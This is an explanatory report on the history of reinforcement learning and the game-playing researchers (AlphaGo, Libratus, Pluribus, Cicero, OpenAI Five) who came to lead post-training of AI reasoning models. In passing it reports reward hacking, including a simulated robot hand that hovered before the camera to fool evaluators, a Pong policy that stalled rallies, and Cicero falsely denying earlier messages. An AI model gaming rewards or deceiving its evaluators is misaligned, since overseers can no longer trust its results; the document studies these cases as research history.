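# Game-playing and theorem-proving researchers in the leadership of AI reasoning models

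## Reinforcement learning and the alignment teams that first ran post-training

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which the model's attempts are scored and whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. OpenAI released o1, the first such model to reach a wide public, in September 2024, and most of the strongest AI systems since then have used the same approach.

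Several of the people who led this work had become known for programs that play Go, poker or the video game Dota 2, or that prove theorems. In *Jakub and Szymon*, a short tribute to two OpenAI researchers, the company's chief executive, Altman, credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with its Dota result, with leading GPT-4's pretraining and, alongside Ilya Sutskever and Lukasz Kaiser, with the initial ideas behind reasoning models. Different people, working in safety or alignment teams, had run OpenAI's first large projects in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Those teams aimed to make AI systems act as people intend.

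Together, these facts suggest that researchers from games took over post-training from alignment researchers. Did they, and if so, did this affect what the laboratories work on, their working culture and the role of safety staff?

One reason for caution is that Kaiser, who is on Altman's list, came from language research. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Another is that the alignment teams' own method began on Atari games.

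### Policies, rewards and the two stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model produces a whole passage by predicting one token after another. It learns to do this in pretraining, by predicting enormous amounts of existing text. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it shapes the model's behavior and abilities.

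In RL, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For any situation, it gives each available action a probability. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. In an Atari game, the situation is the screen, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is the change in score. These terms also apply fairly easily to language models. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, uses the now standard mapping, in which the situation is the text so far and each new token is an action. A pretrained language model is therefore already a fairly competent policy, whereas a game-playing system often starts with random moves.

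Language models lack the built-in score that Atari games have, and nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply.

### Preference tuning began with Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the missing score from people. They were concerned about safety, because a formula that captures a goal only roughly can produce behavior that satisfies the formula but not the goal. In the OpenAI blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray called the project representative of the safety team's work. Their collaborators at DeepMind, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), presented the project in *Learning through human feedback* alongside the company's commitment to a technical AI safety team.

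The method runs three processes at once. A policy acts in a game or a simulation. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the policy trains on its predictions in place of a real score. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model's estimate of how often a person will prefer clip 1 is

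$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Christiano and colleagues likened this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

They tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 comparisons it nearly matched ordinary RL on the robot tasks. The Atari games were harder. The system trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, but it beat the RL baseline on the driving game Enduro because the human judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a clumsier flip.

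The experiments also produced early cases of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between it and the camera, which made it look to the evaluators as if it were grasping the object.

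Christiano and colleagues used standard algorithms for the RL step. One of these, trust region policy optimization, was earlier work by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who researched RL for simulated control. A month after their paper, Schulman's group published a simpler successor that became the main algorithm for preference tuning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses a practical difficulty with this family of methods. They sample actions from the current policy, estimate each action's advantage (how much better it turned out than expected), and adjust the policy to make the better actions likelier. Making many adjustments from one batch of samples often changes the policy so much that performance collapses.

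Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the change. For each action it takes the ratio $q_t$ of the new probability to the old one and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(q_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. At that setting a good action earns no further credit once it has become 20% likelier than it was when the batch began, while changes that make matters worse still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82. The same procedure without any limit averaged −0.39. Schulman and colleagues also compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training on 30 of them, although a more complicated rival finished ahead on 28. There is no language anywhere in the paper.

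### From game scores to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the two lines of work. The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters as the policy, fitted a reward model to people's choices among four candidate texts, and trained the policy with PPO. The team included Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, who had all co-written the Atari paper, and Alec Radford, a co-author of the PPO paper who is much better known for the GPT models.

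Their objective is still the core of preference tuning, which most of the literature calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the model as it was before RL, and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from it. Suppose training has made some response ten times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm is then about 2.3, and the response must score 2.3$\beta$ points higher than before to be worth the change. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. (PPO's clipping is a separate brake. It limits each round of updates, whereas this penalty measures the total distance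 from the starting model.)

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what people have judged, so a high score on very different text may mean nothing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective and a similar reason, warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward.

Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the model's style, and people preferred the result to the model's earlier writing 86% of the time. Summarization was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models were what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy, but did not prefer them to the article's first three sentences. *Learning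 to summarize from human feedback* (2020) continued the project with the same sequence of human comparisons, reward model and PPO.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The method reached a commercial product with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). According to a footnote, it was a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Leike had come from DeepMind and later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The paper's authors included Schulman and, again, Christiano, who was by then at the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had earned a doctorate in learning theory and then researched alignment at OpenAI, eventually running its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

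The team started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO to train the imitating model against that reward, with the drift penalty and an extra term for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. The extra term reversed most of what the team called an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on standard language tests. This was a very simple form of RL, since each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score.

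Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). Some of that margin reflects a weak baseline, since adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt cut the figure to 71%. The test prompts also came mostly from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models. However, people who had supplied none of the training data showed about the same preference, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the labelers who trained it.

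Post-training took far less computing power than pretraining. Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine performing a quadrillion operations a second. The imitation stage alone took 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment work achieved a lot for the computing power it used, at least for their customers' tasks. The figures may also help explain who did the work, since a team could run the company's most important post-training project with a small fraction of the company's computing power.

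The paper's goals clearly reflected the alignment team's leadership. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that were helpful, honest and harmless, and they tested for all three. When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It showed no improvement on tests of social bias, and in most cases it followed instructions even where doing so could cause harm. Although the team's declared purpose was safety, it optimized chiefly for usefulness. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

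ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a weaker example of an alignment team running post-training. Manke, writing for the University of California, describes Schulman as the leader of the reinforcement learning team that developed it, and Patel introduces him in *John Schulman*, a May 2024 podcast interview, as the head of OpenAI's post-training team. So an RL specialist was running the company's best-known post-training project almost two years before o1.

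Christiano has argued that this route to language models did not depend on the alignment teams. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post about whether preference tuning did more good than harm, he wrote that Schulman had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good anyway. Another commenter was unpersuaded because, they wrote, Schulman also had safety motives and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that the work would speed up commercialization. Both were guessing, but the second view has some support, since Schulman had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Christiano and three others in 2016.

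### Rewards that a program can check

Reasoning models rely on a different source of reward. Where a task has a checkable result, such as the answer to a sum or a program that must pass tests, software can do the scoring. *DéjàQ* writes the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho), \qquad r(x,y)\in\{0,1\},$$

which is the formula for preference tuning with a pass or a fail in place of the reward model's opinion. On paper the change is small. In practice it alters what is hard about the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, locates the difficulty of preference tuning in noisy and conflicting human judgments. With a verifiable reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the signal is cleaner but successes may be rare, and the problem becomes one of exploring a vast number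 of possible responses to find them. That is a familiar problem to anyone who has trained a system to win a long game.

A checking program also takes little compute and gives consistent results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, since a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. It says open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be verified this way, so preference tuning still has a role. Reward hacking can also happen with a checker, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats both kinds of reward as proxies for what developers want. It also reports that some recent projects have dropped the drift penalty for rule-based rewards, because it slows training and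 may not help. Dropping the penalty removes one of the constraints that keep a model's writing close to ordinary human text.

### Three senses of lineage

The claim that reasoning models descend from game-playing research can mean that the same people built both, that both use the same methods, or that the same working beliefs guided both. Any one of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

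This report classifies researchers by author lists, job titles and earlier publications. The game-playing lineage consists of researchers whose main earlier published work was on RL or search for games, simulated control or formal proof. Schulman belongs to it, but Christiano does not, because the Atari experiments were a means of studying human oversight. Schulman also helped write InstructGPT and a founding paper on AI safety, so the division between the two groups existed within individual careers as well as between teams. Leadership could therefore pass from one group to the other without bringing in newcomers.

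Tracing a method back to earlier work is easy, so it proves little on its own. An alignment team used PPO, which had been tested on Atari games and simulated robots, to train InstructGPT, so the use of RL in a reasoning model cannot show that game researchers brought it. Techniques that preference tuning did not use would be stronger evidence, such as search through possible continuations, or self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself.

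Working beliefs are the hardest to trace. Altman recalls that Pachocki and Sidor decided to scale up RL to see where it broke, when the conventional wisdom was that it did not scale. A related belief is that a model learns more from real wins than from human opinions. In remarks quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model in preference tuning "just a vibe check". The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM* reports his comparison with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned from games won and lost. Under preference tuning, people would have looked at pairs of Go boards and said which they liked better. Karpathy had trained in computer vision, not in games, so a background in games was evidently not necessary to hold this belief. He made the remarks in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released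 o1, when he could still write that nobody had convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale.

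## Search and self-play in Go, poker and Diplomacy, 2015–2022

DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program in Karpathy's comparison, by first training a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improving it with reinforcement learning from games won and lost. DeepMind also trained a second network to predict the winner from any position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

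DeepMind's next Go program learned entirely through search and self-play, without human games. Preference tuning did not use either of these techniques.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program started with the rules of Go and a network set to random values. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and a value from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The program then checks these quick estimates by looking ahead.

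The method of looking ahead is Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move along that line. To decide which move $a$ to follow from a position $s$, the program picks the one with the highest

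$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far for the move, $P$ is the probability the network initially gave it, $N$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried.

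Suppose there are only two moves, $c$ is 1, and the program has run 100 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 84 | 0.50 | 0.7 × 10 / 85 = 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.3 | 16 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 10 / 17 = 0.18 | 0.63 |

The next simulation tries B, even though A looks better on both counts, because 16 visits provide little evidence. If B's average stays at 0.45, A regains the lead after six more visits to B, because B's bonus shrinks with each one. If B turns out to be stronger than it looked, its average rises and the search keeps visiting it.

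The visit counts then become the lesson. Say B ends up with 1,000 of the 1,600 visits. The search has in effect recommended A with probability 0.375 and B with 0.625, whereas the network had proposed 0.7 and 0.3. Training moves the network's probabilities $p$ towards the search's probabilities $\pi$, and its value $v$ towards the final result of the game $z$, by minimizing

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

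plus a small penalty on large network weights. In the example the second term starts at 0.89 and would reach its minimum, 0.66, if the network came to agree with the search exactly. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This is good evidence that a program can become stronger by learning from the results of its own games than by imitating people, at least in a game whose rules determine the winner.

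A larger version trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. When it played the move the network rated highest, without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. On this scale a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, so a gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to one. The gap understates the contribution of search, because the network had learned entirely from earlier searches.

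In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) adapted the Go algorithm slightly for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the result AlphaZero. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and gained more from extra thinking time. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of how each game worked, which allowed it to plan without being given the rules. It matched or beat earlier systems at Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

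### Poker and the problem of hidden cards

Noam Brown, later one of the researchers behind o1, came to search through poker. He had developed algorithmic trading strategies and then studied the effects of such trading at the Federal Reserve, according to the biography that accompanies Brown's talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*. He then began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Tuomas Sandholm. Brown, in *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, recalls that the annual competition between poker programs had turned into a contest of scaling up models. In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

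Claudico's successors needed a way to plan during play, but AlphaGo's kind of search does not work in poker. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why a poker player, unlike a Go player, cannot ignore positions that the game did not reach.

A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player may sell the coin, which brings in 50 cents on average after heads and costs 50 cents on average after tails. Otherwise the second player guesses how it landed, winning a dollar from the first if right and paying a dollar if wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. The first player then averages the same by playing on as by selling, a gain of 50 cents after heads and a loss of 50 cents after tails, and so can't exploit the second player's strategy. If the two sale prices are swapped,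 the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game is unchanged. Analyzing the guessing game alone is therefore not enough to find either answer.

Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's next program, therefore started with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. Brown and Sandholm (2017) computed it by self-play with counterfactual regret minimization. For each action at each decision, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its current mix of actions. Suppose it folds, calls and raises equally often, and in a simulated hand these actions would yield 0, +6 and −3 chips. The average is 1, so the regret for calling rises by 5, while the regrets for folding and raising fall by 1 and 4. The program then calls more often when it next faces the same decision. Over many games the average regret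 approaches zero. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy then approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to visit even once, so Brown and Sandholm computed Libratus's blueprint strategy for a simplified game. They merged similar bets, and in the last betting round they sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Libratus followed the blueprint closely only in the first two rounds. From the third round on, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play, and recomputed it whenever an opponent made a bet that the simplified game had left out.

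The new strategy has to fit the rest of the game, which was also the problem in the coin game. Libratus handled this by adding an imaginary choice to the calculation. With each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or take the payoff that the blueprint predicts for that hand. If a strategy gave too much away to certain hands, the calculation would reveal it, because an opponent holding those hands would play on. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the predicted payoffs are wrong by at most $\Delta$, a perfect opponent can win at most $2\Delta$ more than against the best possible strategy for that part of the game. A third component used the bets that opponents had actually made to find and fill gaps in the blueprint.

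In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. The match lasted 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino, with a $200,000 prize pool to motivate the players. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and it finished ahead of each player. This was nearly 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's losing result less than two years earlier. Much of the improvement came from solving hands during play, but Libratus also had a better blueprint and a new gap-filling component.

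Libratus always solved a hand to its end, which was too slow in the early rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a method that stops after a few moves and needs much less computation. A chess program can put one estimated value on the position where it stops looking, but a poker program needs more than one because the value depends on how the players would go on to play. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player poker, looked a few moves ahead and then considered several ways the players might continue.

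Brown was by then at Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each time against five professionals from a pool of 13. All 13 had won more than $1 million at poker, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Brown said was roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus also used far less computing than Libratus, with 12,400 core hours for its blueprint against 15 million, and 28 processor cores during play against 1,400.

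The proof that self-play leads to an unbeatable strategy no longer applies with six players, but Pluribus still won at six-player poker. So these methods could work in practice outside the games where theory guaranteed success, although six-player poker still has fixed rules, a clear score and little room for cooperation.

### Cicero gave a language model a plan

Brown's next game, Diplomacy, has much more room for cooperation. Seven players compete for territory, and most of the skill lies in negotiating alliances and judging who will keep to them. Brown said in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, that he first treated the game like poker and tried to compute an unbeatable strategy. That failed because a player who only guards against losing gets little out of potential allies. He compared this approach to speaking English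 at a table where everyone else is speaking French. The program had to model how people actually play and adapt to them.

The result was Cicero, which Brown's team at FAIR announced in late 2022. A planning component chose which moves to aim for, and a language model wrote messages to the other players that fitted those moves. The program placed in the top 10% of human players. Its language model had about 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by later standards, and Brown regarded it as the bottleneck. He estimated that about 99% of the messages were fine, but Cicero occasionally denied having said something that was still visible earlier in the chat. Its opponents weren't expecting a machine and assumed the player was tired or drunk.

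Brown also recalled that AI safety researchers liked the design, and that several contacted him to suggest it as a way to make language models safer. The plan consisted of specific moves, so people could read what the program was trying to do, and the language model was restricted to that plan. In reasoning models, by contrast, the same network does both the planning and the writing, in ordinary text.

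### The argument for test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on a problem when it is used, rather than during training. Brown told Latent Space that in poker, Diplomacy and Hanabi (a cooperative card game), extra computation before each action improved a program's play as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. This is a rough figure from memory that covers three very different games, and it is partly hypothetical because nobody could have trained a poker model 100,000 times larger. But AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search support the same conclusion, and they come from a different team working on a different game.

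Language models had nothing comparable. In early 2023, before he joined OpenAI, Noam Brown observed in an interview with Imbue, titled *Noam Brown, FAIR*, that researchers were scaling up training while the computation behind each answer stayed fixed. Poker and Go programs could spend more computation on a decision, but only with methods built for those games. He thought that a "truly general way" of doing this for any answer would unlock a lot of potential. The interview is better evidence of his views at the time than anything he has said since o1's success.

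Partial solutions existed by then. Researchers had found in 2022 that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers. Another approach was to sample many solutions and take the most common answer. In his lecture, Brown gives the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science, whose score on the MATH benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% this way. The gains stopped before 100 samples, whereas game programs kept improving with more time.

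Brown had already discussed the problem over a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Brown told Latent Space that Sutskever asked him when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown answered that it was quite far away, because larger models alone would become unaffordable before they reached superintelligence, and a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that such a method was needed but said it might not be that hard. Brown now says his view was wrong. He learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on the problem.

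Only Brown's account of this conversation is public, but it is unflattering to him, which makes it easier to believe. If it is accurate, Brown, the poker researcher, did not bring the idea of reasoning models to OpenAI and was the more pessimistic of the two. Sutskever is best known for work on neural networks and language, but he had also worked on Go, so the idea did not necessarily come from outside games research. The reference list of Silver and colleagues' chess paper shows him as a co-author of both the original AlphaGo paper and an earlier one on choosing Go moves with neural networks.

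A developer pays for training once, but for test-time compute with every question. Brown told Latent Space that research also slows down when each experiment has to wait hours or weeks for a model to finish. More recently, he has discussed what test-time compute means for safety testing. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that a single benchmark score hides how much a model improves with more computation. In his Stanford lecture, he notes that tests for dangerous abilities typically spend less than $100 on a task, while a government could easily spend $10 million.

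### Where the analogy with games breaks down

Brown describes AlphaGo as first learning from human games, then adding search, then improving by self-play. Language models have followed the first two steps with pretraining and then reasoning, but he told Latent Space that self-play would not so easily take them far beyond human ability. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat, which is what designers want for chess or Go. Mathematics has no opponent, and if designers invented a contest in which one model sets problems and another solves them, the first could win by asking for 30-digit multiplications, which are hard but teach nothing of interest.

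AlphaGo Zero also depended on perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to determine the position after each move and to score finished games. Silver and colleagues therefore described their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games with no hidden information. There are no comparable rules for determining what a paragraph of advice will lead to or whether it succeeded. Formal mathematics is much closer to a board game because a computer can check each step of a proof, and DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied AlphaZero's methods to it.

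The search techniques transfer badly even from one game to another. The poker programs assign a probability to each of the 1,326 two-card hands an opponent might hold. That is impossible in Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces, where Brown puts the number of arrangements at close to 40 factorial. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later tried tree search on one without success.

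More thinking time doesn't help with every question. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview about o1, Brown contrasted solving a Sudoku puzzle with naming the capital of Bhutan. Anyone can recognize a finished Sudoku, so trying more possibilities eventually leads to the solution. Someone who doesn't know the capital could think for two years without getting any closer. Extra computation helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, which is also when developers can most easily write a verifiable reward.

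Brown thinks one belief from game research, that AI should learn without human data, held the field back. AlphaGo had begun with human games, but many deep reinforcement learning researchers came to see human data as an impurity, and AlphaZero's success without it encouraged them. Brown told Sequoia Capital that this focus on learning from scratch was part of the reason they paid too little attention to the GPT models, which learned from enormous amounts of human text. A program can start learning Go from random moves because the rules still produce a winner, but a model that writes random text will almost never produce a correct proof. He doubts that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would have achieved much.

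## OpenAI's Dota 2 team and its rise to the head of research, 2017–2024

OpenAI's best-known games project was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Like AlphaGo Zero and Libratus, OpenAI Five relied on self-play, but it used no search. It beat the world champions in April 2019. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor set the project's research direction, and Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024.

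### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the project's beginnings in *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a Y Combinator podcast interview with him and Sidor. The team went down a list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch and chose Dota 2 because it ran on Linux and had an interface for outside programs. Rafał Józefowicz, who started the project with Brockman, spent about three months writing a bot with hand-coded rules. Pachocki built another using reinforcement learning, and after a week or two of work it was beating the hand-coded bot.

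The team began with a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017 it took its bot to The International, the annual championship, in Seattle. The bot lost a game to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought an item early that had not appeared in its training games. Retraining from scratch would have taken two weeks, so Pachocki, Sidor, Brockman and a few others stayed up all night to add the purchase to the training games and alter the network partway through training. Three days after the loss, the bot won every game against SumaiL, one of the best players in the world.

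### How OpenAI Five worked

The full game is much harder, mainly because it is so long. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical match at 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted about seven times a second, or some 20,000 times per match, compared with around 150 moves in a game of Go.

Before each action, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing information available to a human player, such as the position and health of every visible unit, so it did not have to interpret the picture on the screen. It then gave a probability to each available action, such as attacking a particular enemy or moving to a particular spot. On average, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions, depending on which hero it was. The network had 159 million parameters, most of them in a layer that carried information forward from one moment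 to the next. Each of the five heroes was controlled by its own copy of the network.

The team trained the program with PPO, using the usual clipping value of 0.2. Filip Wolski, who co-wrote the PPO paper, was on the Dota team. The program started with random parameters, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, which kept it from learning a strategy that worked only against the current version.

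Much of the difficulty was running this on thousands of machines at once. In the team's system, called Rapid, ordinary processors ran the games, one pool of graphics processors (GPUs) chose the actions, and another pool of up to 1,536 GPUs updated the network. Each update at that scale used nearly three million moments of play.

PPO learns best from games played by the current network, but games were long enough for the network to change a lot before one finished. At first, the machines playing the games sent in data only when a game was complete. By then the data was several hours old, and Berner and colleagues found that updates based on it were often useless or destructive. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 256 actions, or about 34 seconds of play, and collected a new copy of the network roughly once a minute. In small-scale tests, learning slowed significantly when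 the data was only eight versions old, equivalent to a few minutes of the full training run, which lasted months. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

### A hand-made reward

A single win or loss after 20,000 actions gives little information about which actions were good. The team therefore also added points for events that people who know the game consider good and subtracted points for bad ones. Winning added 5 points and a hero's death subtracted 1. Each unit of gold added 0.006, and destroying an enemy building added between 2.25 and 6. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward, so that the two sides could not both gain by peacefully collecting gold.

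Another adjustment, which the team called team spirit, dealt with the division of rewards among the five heroes. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 3.8 points and each of the others receives 0.3. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 1. OpenAI started with a low $\tau$ so that each hero could learn which of its actions earned points, then raised it to 1 during training to encourage cooperation.

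OpenAI Five therefore learned from more than just winning. The team did train a version of its one-on-one bot on wins and losses alone. According to OpenAI (2018), that version learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professionals, but not that of the best version. Karpathy's contrast between real wins and human opinions fits Go better than Dota, where the reward included people's opinions about good play from the start. Unlike in preference tuning, the team wrote those opinions down once, as a formula that a program could compute from the state of the game.

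### Changing the game and the network during training

The training run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. During those ten months Dota's publisher, Valve, changed the rules several times, and the team kept adding items, actions and information that the first version lacked. Starting again after every change would have been too expensive, so the team developed the overnight repairs from Seattle into a set of tools it called surgery.

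The simplest case is a new input. If part of the network computes $y = Wx$ from its existing inputs $x$, and the team adds new inputs $x'$, the enlarged network starts with zeros in the new positions:

$$y = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx.$$

The program plays exactly as before, and training changes the zeros if the new information helps. The team could not make every change while keeping play exactly the same. To double the size of the network's memory layer, it set the new connections to small random values, as large as possible without noticeably harming play. It introduced new actions in a growing share of the training games.

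The team carried out more than 20 of these operations and moved to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against the world champions. It later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun took two months to train and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. So surgery had saved a lot of time, but it had probably left the original program weaker than it could have been.

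### Results and computing power

OpenAI Five lost to professional teams at The International in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. After the match, OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute. By then the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

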